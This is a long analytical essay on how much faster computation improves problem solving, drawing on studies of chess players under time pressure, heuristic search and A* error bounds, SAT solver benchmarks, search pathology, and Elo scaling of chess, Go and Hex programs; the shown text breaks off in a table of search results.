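
In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot studied how chess players choose their moves. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* recounts de Groot's finding that world-class players did not consider many more moves than weaker experts, but turned to the good ones much earlier. De Groot reported that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. If the comparison is right, an amateur thinking 180 times faster would still have understood the position less well than Euwe after five seconds. De Groot seems to have meant the comparison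 as a summary of what he saw, not as a measured ratio.

A later paper, *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996), examined how well players perform when they have to hurry. It used matches in which Garry Kasparov, one of the world's best grandmasters, played several strong opponents at once, with far less time for each move than in a tournament. By Gobet and Simon's estimate, his playing strength fell only slightly, by about 100 points on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% of the available points. That is not a small loss for a top player, since it would have taken Kasparov from first in the world to about tenth.

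Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, used three samples of blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. The blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in the players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Burns also found that fast play narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker players, though less so among the best. Searching through possible moves must therefore contribute something to a strong player's advantage, but players rank in mostly the same order when they have little time to search.

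*There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) challenges the assumption that blitz leaves almost no time to calculate moves and replies. If good players calculate accurately even at that speed, a high correlation between blitz and normal strength doesn't show that they rely mainly on recognising patterns. The correlation also doesn't measure how much everyone would gain from extra time. If every player became 500 rating points stronger in slow games, the ranking and the correlation would stay the same.

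Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared how often the same top grandmasters blundered in slow and rapid games. The slow games were played at about three minutes a move, and the rapid games, from six editions of a tournament in Monaco, at less than thirty seconds a move. A computer identified blunders, generally moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than its own choice. According to Gobet's account of the study, the players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in rapid ones. When they played at about the rapid speed without seeing the board, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from the rapid figure.

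When players had more than six times as long to think, they therefore made about 27% fewer blunders. A player who makes 40 moves a game would blunder once every five games instead of once every three or four. Chabris and Hearst called the difference substantial and took it as evidence that looking ahead is important. Gobet replied that if search were the key to grandmaster play, cutting the time by a factor of six should have worsened play more than it did.

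We can use the two figures to make a rough guess about a larger speed-up. If each sixfold increase in thinking time removed another 27% of blunders, a thousandfold increase would reduce them from about 5 to 1.5 per 1,000 moves. That would be a substantial gain, but nobody has tested whether the trend continues, and a grandmaster with 50 hours for a move would probably get tired of the position. The count also leaves out small errors. Gobet points out that strong players often lose because these accumulate, and extra time may prevent them more or less effectively than it prevents blunders.

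### Why slow moves are often worse

Some evidence seems to show that thinking for longer makes chess players worse. In *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions*, Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2022) studied 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games between players rated at least 2,500, about grandmaster level. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often know by heart, and used the chess program Stockfish to find the best move in each position. Each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3-percentage-point lower chance of playing Stockfish's choice. Adjusting for the time left on the clock and two measures of difficulty reduced the figure to 1.6 points.

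However, the players chose how long to think, and they thought longest when they could not see what to do. A grandmaster who spots a winning capture plays it at once, while one facing several unclear plans may use twenty minutes and still choose badly. Stockfish can't measure exactly how difficult a position seems to a person, so the adjustment doesn't fully remove this effect. The data therefore don't show that a player would have found a better move by stopping sooner.

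Time left on the clock predicts move quality a little better. Among moves that took equally long, each extra minute remaining was associated with a 0.06-percentage-point higher chance of playing the best move. At that rate, an extra hour would add about 3.6 points. Sunde and colleagues think this may be because players with more time left are under less stress or mental load. If so, even this small gain isn't due to extra calculation.

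Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, judged chess moves by a better standard. They used positions with at most six pieces, for which a table lists the result of perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. Their data included 24.6 million decisions in these positions by amateurs playing online. To study the effect of time, they used the many games in which each player had three minutes in total.

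The amateurs' blunder rate rose sharply as they ran out of time, but it was nearly flat once they had more than about ten seconds left. The difficulty of the position, which Anderson and colleagues measured as the share of legal moves that would be blunders, had a much larger effect. Players of middling strength with 8 to 12 seconds left blundered less often than similar players who had over a minute left but faced positions where that share was 20 percentage points higher. Skill did not fully protect players from difficult positions either. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones.

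The flat part of the curve covers only a small range of thinking times. A player with a minute left in a three-minute game won't spend all of it on one move, so the comparison is mostly between a few seconds of thought and a few seconds more. We can't tell from it how an hour of thought would affect play.

Extra time reduced the blunder rate proportionally more for stronger players than for weaker ones, presumably because better players know which moves need the extra time. If the pattern held at much higher speeds, speeding up a good thinker and a poor one equally would widen the gap between them.

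All these chess studies leave out the possibility that a fast mind could use much of its extra time to study chess. At a thousand times normal speed, three minutes a move would give an amateur 50 hours, and a 40-move game would give 2,000 hours, about a working year. De Groot thought that grandmasters see the good moves early because of knowledge they gained through years of practice and study. If he was right, a fast amateur who studied for long enough might get much closer to a grandmaster's level than one who used every hour to calculate more moves.

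## What does a faster machine gain from a poor search?

A fast chess amateur could spend some of the extra time studying, but a search program with fixed methods can only examine more possibilities. How much it gains depends on how quickly the possibilities multiply as it searches further ahead. If every step multiplies them by the same factor, a machine a thousand times faster searches only a few steps further.

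### Three more steps

Suppose a program has ten options at every step. It must examine 10 positions to look one step ahead, 100 to look two steps ahead and a million to look six. With a branching factor of *b*, there are *b*<sup>*d*</sup> positions at a depth of *d* steps. (Positions at earlier steps add little to the total.)

In the same time, a machine *s* times faster can examine *s* × *b*<sup>*d*</sup> positions. If this takes the search *x* steps further, then

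*b*<sup>*d*+*x*</sup> = *s* × *b*<sup>*d*</sup>

Dividing both sides by *b*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves *b*<sup>*x*</sup> = *s*, so

*x* = log *s* / log *b*

With ten options at each step and a thousand times the speed, *x* is 3, so a program that looked six steps ahead can now look nine. A program that already looked sixty steps ahead would also gain only three, because *x* doesn't depend on the original depth.

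| Options at each step | Extra steps at 10 times the speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| 30 (roughly as in chess) | 0.7 | 2 | 4 |

The work required for many useful computations grows far more slowly than this. The standard method for solving *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns takes about *n*<sup>3</sup> operations. A machine a thousand times faster can therefore solve a system ten times as large in the same time, such as 1,000 equations instead of 100, since 10<sup>3</sup> is 1,000. Extra speed multiplies the size of the problem it can handle, whereas in a search tree it only lets the machine look a fixed number of steps further ahead.

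Looking even three steps further ahead can be valuable. If the shortest solution is eight steps long, a program that looks six steps ahead will miss it and one that looks nine steps ahead will find it.

A better heuristic can also let a program search further ahead, by reducing the number of options it considers. Suppose a heuristic can safely rule out five of the ten options at each step. A search of a million positions then reaches 8.6 steps instead of 6. Without the heuristic, the program would need a machine about 380 times faster to look that far. The heuristic helps more on a faster machine. If the program can search a trillion positions, the heuristic extends the search from 12 steps to 17.2, which would otherwise require a machine about 150,000 times faster.

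A heuristic also takes time to compute. If this one made each position take ten times as long to examine, the program could examine only 100,000 positions instead of a million. It would still search 7.2 steps ahead, further than the 6 it reached without the heuristic.

### A heuristic that is wrong by one

A planner is a program that looks for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. Many planners use A\*, a search method that Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael published in 1968. For each state *s* it has reached, A\* computes

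*f*(*s*) = *g*(*s*) + *h*(*s*)

where *g* is the cost of getting there from the start and *h* is the heuristic's estimate of the cost still to come. It always examines the state with the lowest total next. If the heuristic never overestimates, the first complete plan that A\* selects in this way is a cheapest one, because no state still waiting could lead to a cheaper plan.

Even a good heuristic may not keep this search small. In 1977 Ira Pohl proved that if the heuristic is never wrong by more than a fixed amount, the number of states A\* examines grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. His proof assumes a single goal state and only one route to each state. Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, showed that without these assumptions the search can grow exponentially even when the heuristic is wrong by only one.

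Some researchers have studied "almost perfect" heuristics, which always give the true remaining cost minus a small constant. Planning programs are unlikely to have heuristics this good. For the harder of the standard test problems, a fast way to compute one would prove that P equals NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

One example is Gripper, a standard test for planners in which a robot with two arms has to carry balls from one room to another. Each pick-up, drop and crossing counts as one action. The shortest plan is to carry two balls at a time, which takes 47 actions for 16 balls.

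A\* treats every ball as a separate object. When the robot has moved four of the 16 balls, any of 1,820 sets of four could be in the second room. Each set is a different state, and each state lies on some shortest plan. An accurate heuristic can't rule any of them out because they are equally good. If the heuristic is one too low, each of these states has a total of 46, one less than the true minimum. A\* has to examine every state with that total to show that no 46-action plan exists. With a perfect heuristic, it could follow one shortest plan to the end.

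The number of states in a task with *n* balls is

*S*<sub>*n*</sub> = 2 × (2<sup>*n*</sup> + 2*n* × 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> + *n*(*n*−1) × 2<sup>*n*−2</sup>)

The first 2 stands for the robot's two possible locations. The three terms in brackets count the arrangements in which it holds no balls, one ball or two. Helmert and Röger proved that for an even number of balls, A\* with an error of one must examine three fewer than half of these states.

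| Balls | Actions in the shortest plan | States A\* must examine |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11 | 125 |
| 8 | 23 | 5,885 |
| 16 | 47 | 5,046,269 |
| 24 | 71 | 2.7 billion |
| 32 | 95 | 1.2 trillion |

If a machine can handle at most 16 balls, one a thousand times faster can handle 24 but not 26, which would take about 2,500 times as much work as 16. A machine a million times faster could handle 32. When the heuristic's error is three or more, A\* examines almost every state and does no better than a search with no heuristic.

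A person who sees that the balls are interchangeable can move any number of them without searching, by carrying two at a time. A planner can use the same idea by recording only how many balls are in each room and how many the robot is holding. The 16-ball task then has 96 states instead of about 10 million, and the 24-ball task has 144 instead of 5.5 billion. For 24 balls, this helps more than a millionfold increase in speed would. Helmert and Röger report that planners using this approach can solve Gripper tasks of any size quickly, but that there were still few general methods for finding such symmetries.

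Other simple tasks behave the same way. One is to take the top block off a tower and rebuild the tower with that block at the bottom. With an error of one, A\* must examine at least 254 states for a tower of eight blocks and at least 2.6 million for a tower of fourteen. Helmert and Röger chose some of their examples to be hard, so these figures don't show how A\* performs on an average planning task.

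A single error in the heuristic can also greatly enlarge the search when some actions cost much more than others. Wilt and Ruml (2011) showed in *Cost-Based Heuristic Search is Sensitive to the Ratio of Operator Costs* that an error of size *e* can add at least *b*<sup>*e*/2*c*</sup> states to the search, where *c* is the cost of the cheapest action and *b* is the number of such actions available at each step. With ten actions of cost 1, an error of 6 adds a thousand states, and an error of 12 adds a million. The formula assumes that the extra paths don't lead to dead ends or to states the search has already seen.

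Wilt and Ruml tested the effect on a puzzle of sorting a row of ten numbers by repeatedly reversing a run of them at the front. A\* examined 69 states when every move had the same weight, and 3,711 when a move's weight was the sum of the numbers it reversed.

### When any plan will do

The Gripper result is about plans that are provably the shortest. Helmert and Röger say the main difficulty is proving that no shorter plan exists, not finding a good one. The two leading optimal planners they discuss could solve at most eight of the 20 standard Gripper tasks within reasonable limits. FF, a planner that accepts any plan that works, solved all 20 in a few milliseconds.

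Most practical tasks are closer to what FF does. A removal firm, for example, doesn't need proof that its van made the fewest possible trips. The exponential computation required for such a proof is therefore no reason to think that speed is useless for these tasks.

The heuristic is still very important. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found this in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* when they put good heuristics into a slow planner. For each of eight kinds of planning task, they asked a language model to write 25 heuristics as short programs and kept the one that did best on practice tasks. They tested it on 90 new tasks of the same kind, most of them much larger. In one kind, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks, the practice tasks had up to 29 blocks and the test tasks up to 488. The planner had 30 minutes per task and accepted any valid plan.

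In one test, better heuristics more than made up for slower code. A planner written in Python, a slow programming language, solved 120 of 720 tasks with no heuristic. It solved 243 with FF's heuristic, which planners have used widely for two decades, and 373 with heuristics written by the model DeepSeek R1. With R1's heuristics, it solved more tasks than a much faster C++ planner did with FF's heuristic.

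The gain varied a lot between kinds of task. In one kind, an agent walks down a one-way corridor and needs a fresh spanner for every loose nut at the end, so it can't finish if it leaves too many spanners behind. The planner solved 30 of these 90 tasks with no heuristic, 30 with FF's and 70 with R1's. In the tasks that involved painting floor tiles, it solved only 4 with R1's heuristic and 10 with FF's. The DeepSeek models needed five to seven hours to create a heuristic for each kind of task, though the planner can then use it on any number of new tasks of that kind.

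A heuristic that works across many kinds of task is harder to improve. *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (2026) describes a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote such heuristics. The best rewritten heuristic solved 368 of 720 test tasks, while the strongest of 19 existing heuristics solved 352.

In *LLM-Evolved Pattern Generators for Optimal Classical Planning*, Phung, Drexler and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce heuristics that never overestimate the distance to the goal, so A\* can still guarantee a shortest plan. On several kinds of task, their planner solved as many problems as the best general methods and evaluated each state substantially faster. But Helmert and Röger's limit applies to these heuristics too, so unless a heuristic is perfect, A\* must still examine half the states in Gripper.

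### Old programs on new computers

An experiment on logical satisfiability compared the benefits of faster computers and better programs. The programs, called solvers, decide whether a set of yes-or-no variables can take values that meet every condition on a list. Engineers use them for tasks such as checking circuit designs. With *n* variables there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so trying them all soon becomes impossible as *n* grows.

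Solvers have long used better methods than this. In the early 1990s most used DPLL, which is named after its inventors' initials. They guessed the value of one variable, worked out what followed, and backed up if they reached a contradiction. In the late 1990s solvers began to use clause learning, which derives new constraints from contradictions.

Suppose a solver is working on a school timetable, and its third and seventh guesses can't both be right, but the contradiction appears only after twenty more unrelated guesses. Without clause learning, the solver may keep changing those twenty guesses and reach the same contradiction up to a million times. Clause learning lets it trace the contradiction to the third and seventh guesses and add a condition that forbids the pair.

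Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran three solvers from 1996–2003 and three from 2016–2019 on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019 (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, 2020). Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems. The new computer's clock ran about six times as fast as the old one's. The new computer also did more work per clock cycle, but it was probably far less than a thousand times as fast overall.

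| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

Grasp solved only three more problems after twenty years of progress in hardware, which supports doubts about the value of speed. The results for siege support the opposite view. It solved two and a half times as many problems on the new machine as on the old one, and overtook one of the new solvers running on the old machine.

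The old solvers solved an average of 53 problems on the old computer and 80 on the new one, while the new solvers solved 94 and 191. The new computer therefore helped the new solvers more, adding about 97 problems compared with about 27 for the old solvers. Switching to the new solvers without changing the computer added about 41 problems. Changing both added 138, about twice the sum of the gains from changing each alone.

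The choice of problems may account for part of this. Fichte and colleagues selected a set on which Glucose did well on modern hardware, because they wanted problems that were hard but not hopeless. Developers had also tuned the newer solvers to modern processors, which may have hurt their performance on the old computer. MapleSat19 did very poorly there, and Fichte and colleagues could only guess why. They also limited every solver to 512 megabytes of memory, and warn that other solvers or problems might give different results.

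The averages also make hardware look less useful than a combined count does. The three old solvers solved 124 different problems between them on the new computer, and the three new solvers also solved 124 on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues conclude that there was no clear winner, but that better algorithms were at least as important as better hardware.

They also tested solvers by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had implemented several generations of methods in a uniform style, so this comparison depends less on differences between programmers. Knuth's DPLL solver solved six problems on the old computer and four on the new one, while his clause-learning solver went from 31 to 98. However, when a separate program first simplified the problems, the DPLL solver went from 4 to 45. Even the older method could gain a lot from speed once the problems had been made easier.

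### When looking further makes choices worse

A faster machine can also make a program choose worse moves. Game programs commonly use minimax to look ahead. The program uses a heuristic to estimate the value of the positions at the far end of its search, then works backwards to its next move, assuming that it will choose the highest value on its own turns and its opponent will choose the lowest. Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, showed that in some games a deeper search gives worse moves, an effect called search pathology. Programmers had long assumed that a deeper search would give better ones.

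Nau analysed a game invented by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The board is a grid of squares, each with a random value of 1 or 0. Two players take turns cutting the board in half, one vertically and the other horizontally, and throwing one half away until one square is left. The player who moved last wins if that square is a 1 and loses if it is a 0. A natural heuristic is to count the 1s on the remaining board.

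Nau calculated how often a program would choose correctly between a winning move and a losing one with 15 moves left to play:

| Moves the program looks ahead | Chance of the right choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% |
| 5 | 56.3% |
| 10 | 53.8% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 14 | 100% |

Looking ten moves ahead instead of one means examining 512 times as many final positions. A player who used a machine 500 times faster to search that much deeper would choose worse moves than before. At thirteen moves, the program does barely better than tossing a coin. At fourteen, it can work out who wins and never makes a mistake. Enough extra speed therefore solves the problem in a short game like this one, but no computer can search a long game to the end.

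The heuristic isn't unusually bad, and it becomes much more accurate as the game nears its end. A deeper search therefore uses better estimates but still makes worse choices. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, explains that minimax tends to magnify errors because it repeatedly takes the highest value. The highest of several uncertain estimates is often too high.

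Nau then changed how the board was set up so that positions close together in the game tree had similar strength. In Pearl's game, the two halves of a board are independent, so one can be hopeless while the other is winning. Nau kept the moves, the aim and the heuristic the same, but the pathology disappeared. With 14 moves left, the program chose correctly 88% of the time when it looked one move ahead and 98% of the time when it looked twelve ahead.

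Chess is more like the second game, since a player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead after the next move. Nau suggested this as one reason chess programs improve with deeper search. In Abramson's experiment in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013), the pathology vanished when the program could recognise wins at various depths and not only at the very end. This may be another reason, since checkmate can come early in chess. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) attributes the pathology to the mathematical models, and shows that a more realistic model of the heuristic's errors is enough to remove it.

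These explanations are compatible. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found that pathology is worst when there are many options at each step, when neighbouring positions have unrelated values and when the heuristic can give only a few different scores. Chess has many options at each step, but its positions change gradually and its programs use finely graded scores. Some parts of the game can still show the effect.

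Newer search methods can also choose worse moves when they search more. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through the Go program AlphaGo. The method builds its tree gradually and judges a move by the average result of the positions it has examined after that move. The tests used artificial games in which the researchers could set how often a move other than the best one throws away a win. When every such move threw away the win, the method chose worse as its search grew, whatever the other settings. It could do well with a tree of 100 positions and worse with one of 10,000. When only half of these moves threw away the win, the effect almost disappeared.

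They also proved that the method can go wrong even with a perfect heuristic if its settings make it explore all moves about equally. Far down the tree, the share of winning positions is nearly the same after a good move as after a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish the good move from the bad one.

Real games contain positions like these. In 40 to 50% of the chess positions that Nguyen and Ramanujan sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed who was winning, according to Stockfish. But they didn't show that the method plays chess worse when given more time, and they left the question of real games to later work.

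Stronger evidence comes from outside two-player games. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko studied characters finding their way across maps from commercial computer games. These characters have to start moving before the program has planned the whole route. In over 90% of the problems in the study, looking further ahead made the choices worse to some degree.

A search guided by unreliable scores can also lose its advantage as it grows, even if its results don't get worse. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares two ways of solving mathematics problems with language models. In one, a second model scores partial solutions and the program continues only the highest-scoring ones. In the other, the program generates many complete solutions. The guided search did better with little computation, but the other method overtook it when both had more,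 because the scoring model sometimes rejected partial solutions that would have worked.

*Learning to Play* says that pathology is uncommon in practice, so it is a weak general argument against speed. A programmer can also avoid it by measuring how accuracy changes with depth, as Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend, and stopping the search at the most accurate depth. A faster machine will then give the same answer sooner. Chess programmers had little need for such a limit. Nau observed in 1982 that the most successful chess programs searched as deeply as they could, even if that required a faster but less accurate heuristic.

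## How much did speed do for chess and Go programs?

Chess programs have improved for more than sixty years as computers became faster, and this is the strongest evidence that speed helps. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes the first of these programs, which Alan Turing wrote in the early 1950s, when no computer could run it. It looked only two moves ahead, and working out one move by hand took 15 to 30 minutes. A computer from 2017 could find the same move in under five milliseconds, but the program would play no better than it did on paper unless a programmer used the time saved to make it look further ahead, as later programmers did.

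### What a rating measures

Chess players and programmers measure strength on the scale that Arpad Elo designed. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is *D* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*D*/400</sup>)

For a lead of 242 points, 10<sup>−242/400</sup> is about 0.25, so *E* is 1/1.25, or 80%.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score |
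|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 242 | 80% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, puts an average club player at about 1500 and grandmasters above 2500. Predictions depend only on the difference between two players' ratings, so adding a thousand points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, warns that the rating system also assumes a consistent order of strength, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. Rock-paper-scissors has no such order, so ratings would not help predict who wins.

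### Deep Blue and the price of looking further

IBM's computer Deep Blue examined 200 million chess positions a second on 480 specialised processors, or 36 billion in a three-minute move. In 1996 it won a game against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. When planning the hardware, its builders expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points.

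Thompson and colleagues found a similar figure when they compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Among the 31 programs in their main analysis, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted statistically for 88% of the variation in strength. Among 104 Go programs, a tenfold increase was associated with 246 more points, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation. One reason may be that Go programs improved sharply in 2006, when programmers adopted a better algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search.

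In both chess and Go, each time computing power was multiplied by a given factor, playing strength rose by the same amount. This fits the exponential growth of search trees, because multiplying a program's speed lets it search only a fixed number of moves deeper. In experiments with his chess program Belle, the computer scientist Ken Thompson found that each extra ply (one move by one player) added about 200 rating points on average.

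If a ply adds 200 points and ten times the computing power adds 242, each extra ply takes about 10<sup>200/242</sup>, or 6.7, times as much computation. This factor is far below 30, the approximate number of legal moves in a typical position, because chess programs use alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it already has, it stops examining that move, because one such reply is enough to reject it. At best, pruning reduces the factor to about the square root of the number of legal moves, or 5.5 for 30 moves.

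### How much of the gain came from software?

The 242 points can't all be due to hardware, because programmers were also improving their methods during the same decades. In a plot of strength against computing power, gains from better methods look like gains from hardware. Chess programs used an average of 38% more computing power each year, or about ten times more every seven years. If faster hardware added 120 points in seven years and better software added another 120, the plot would show 240 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. That is the same result as if hardware had produced the whole gain, and the fit could be equally close.

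The measure of computing power for chess adds to the problem, because Thompson and colleagues counted positions per second, which also rises when a programmer writes more efficient code. They acknowledge that their estimate of computing power's contribution implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They defend their claim that computing power caused the gains by citing experiments, such as weather forecasters running the same calculation for longer to see whether the result improves. Such experiments show that more computation helps, but not how many of the 242 points came from hardware rather than software.

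A cleaner test keeps the software fixed and changes the amount of computation. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt at this. The author first matched Rebel 6, a chess program (or "engine") from the 1990s, against a recent version of Stockfish. Stockfish won all 1,000 games. This shows that Rebel was much weaker even on a modern machine, but not by how much, because no finite rating lead gives an expected score of 100% under the Elo formula.

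The author then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, by giving them different amounts of thinking time. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Over those eight years, good desktop processors became about eight times faster at running Stockfish, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second. Eight times the computation made Stockfish 3 stronger by 189 points, enough to score about 75% against a copy of itself without the extra time.

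The share of the gap that the faster hardware closed depends on the ratings used. An independent list puts the two versions 379 points apart, so the hardware closed 50% of the gap. The Stockfish team's own tests put them 631 points apart, which lowers the figure to 30%, but these tests match new versions against old ones and tend to inflate differences. The post concludes that computing power explains 30 to 50% of the progress in computer chess and better algorithms explain the rest.

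That conclusion probably overstates hardware's contribution. Both ratings compare the two versions on roughly equal hardware, so the whole gap comes from software and the hardware gain is additional. Someone who replaced both the engine and the computer would have gained about 379 + 189 = 568 points, a third of them from hardware. With the team's ratings, hardware's share is 23%. These shares may still be too high, because they assume that Stockfish 13 gains as much from extra speed as Stockfish 3 does, and stronger engines may gain less.

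The author tested only games of 30 seconds or less but expected longer games to give a similar result. Much of the eightfold gain was in throughput rather than the speed of each core, since the 2013 processor had four cores and the 2021 one had sixteen. But the experiment gave Stockfish 3 more time instead of more cores, so the 189-point gain measures what a single faster processor would add.

Thompson and colleagues cite a 2020 post by Hippke, who found that a modern chess engine would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 personal computer with a single 486 processor. So better software could have replaced Deep Blue's 480 processors three years before the match. But nobody had that software in 1994, and fast computers helped people develop it. The Stockfish team tests whether a change is an improvement by having the new version play the old one, and a faster machine can play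 more of these games in a day. A comparison that holds the software fixed leaves out this benefit of speed.

### Judgement with and without search

Programs in the AlphaGo family make it possible to measure judgement and search separately. Their judgement comes from a neural network, which looks at a position and gives each legal move a probability of being the best, along with an estimate of who will win. Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to decide which moves to explore. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives the rule that one such program follows. At each position in the tree, it takes the move with the highest total of

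*Q* + 1.5 × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the average value the search has found after that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. *P* is the network's probability for the move, *n* is how many times the search has tried it, and *N* is how many times the search has visited the position.

Suppose the search has visited a position with three legal moves 100 times:

| Move | *P* | *n* | *Q* | Second term | Total |
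|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.89 | 90 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.10 | 9 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The program tries B next. It hasn't tried C yet because the network gave C a low probability. (An untried move starts with a value somewhat below the position's own.) If the network had given C a probability of 0.1, the second term would be 1.5 and the program would try C immediately. A good network therefore saves a lot of searching, but the program can take a long time to find the best move if the network wrongly gives it a low probability.

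In 2017 DeepMind tested the Go program AlphaGo Zero with and without search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports that the network alone, playing its most probable move, had an Elo rating of 3,055. This was only 89 points below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which did use search. With five seconds of search per move, AlphaGo Zero's rating rose to 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program. That prediction is too extreme to check, but the gain from search was clearly enormous.

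Without search, the networks in the original AlphaGo played as well as the best existing programs, which simulated thousands of games to choose a move (Silver, 2016).

However, AlphaGo Zero's judgement was a product of fast search. The program started from random play and practised against itself, choosing each move with a search of 1,600 simulations that took about 0.4 seconds. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had selected and the winner of each game, and used the improved network in the next round of games. In its first three days the program played 4.9 million games, which would take a person about 560 years at one game an hour without sleep.

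After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, using 4 specialised chips while its opponent used 48. Much of this training took place in parallel, so it is better evidence for the value of throughput than for that of one fast chain of thought. The rounds of training still had to run in sequence, because each network learned from games that earlier ones had played.

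DeepMind then applied the method to chess in a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a 100-game match in which AlphaZero and Stockfish each had a minute per move. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, about 875 times as many. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72, for a score of 64%, which corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points.

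The result shows that examining more positions doesn't guarantee better play, but AlphaZero did not win with less computation. It ran on four chips built for neural networks, while Stockfish ran 64 threads on ordinary processors, and evaluating one position with a large network takes many millions of multiplications. AlphaZero used its computation to evaluate fewer positions more thoroughly. It also gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, and strong human players likewise reduced their blunders proportionally more than weak ones when they had longer to think.

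### Trading practice for search

A faster machine can use its speed to practise before the game or to search during it. Jones measured how well practice and search can replace each other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect their own two sides. He chose Hex partly because its difficulty is easy to vary by changing the board size. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 versions of them during training.

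Ten times the training computation added about 500 Elo points, except at the lowest and highest levels of play. A program with twice as much training computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the games. Jones points out that the odds are the same in a simple contest where each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computation, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent has a two-thirds chance of winning, and a player with ten times as many has a 10 in 11 chance. He suggests that Hex might work similarly, with more computation giving a program more strategies to choose from, but he says the match may be a coincidence.

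To compare training with search, Jones let the 9×9 programs examine between 1 and 512 positions per move. With ten times as much training, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. If a program with one hour of training needs to examine 150 positions to reach a certain strength, a program with ten hours of training needs only about 10. This trade-off ends at one position per move, the least a program can search.

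Extra speed may be better used for search if a program needs one excellent move, and for training if it needs a million good ones. Training is done once and reduces the computation needed for every later move, while a search has to be repeated for each move. But a search has to solve only the position on the board, whereas training has to prepare the network for any position it may meet.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Neumann and Gros found a similar relation between training and strength in Connect Four and Pentago. These games and Hex are all much simpler than chess or Go, and a program can reach perfect play in Hex on small boards. Jones's best programs played about as well as an existing program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and no amount of speed can improve on perfect play. Adding one to the board's width multiplied the training needed for perfect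 play by seven, so a machine ten times faster could master a board only about one size larger.

### The last tenfold increase

Braun trained an AlphaZero-style chess program in two and a half days on an eight-graphics-card computer rented for about $43. He tested the program with different amounts of search. One search here means following one path down the tree of possible moves to a new position, which the network then evaluates.

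| Searches per move | Elo rating | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
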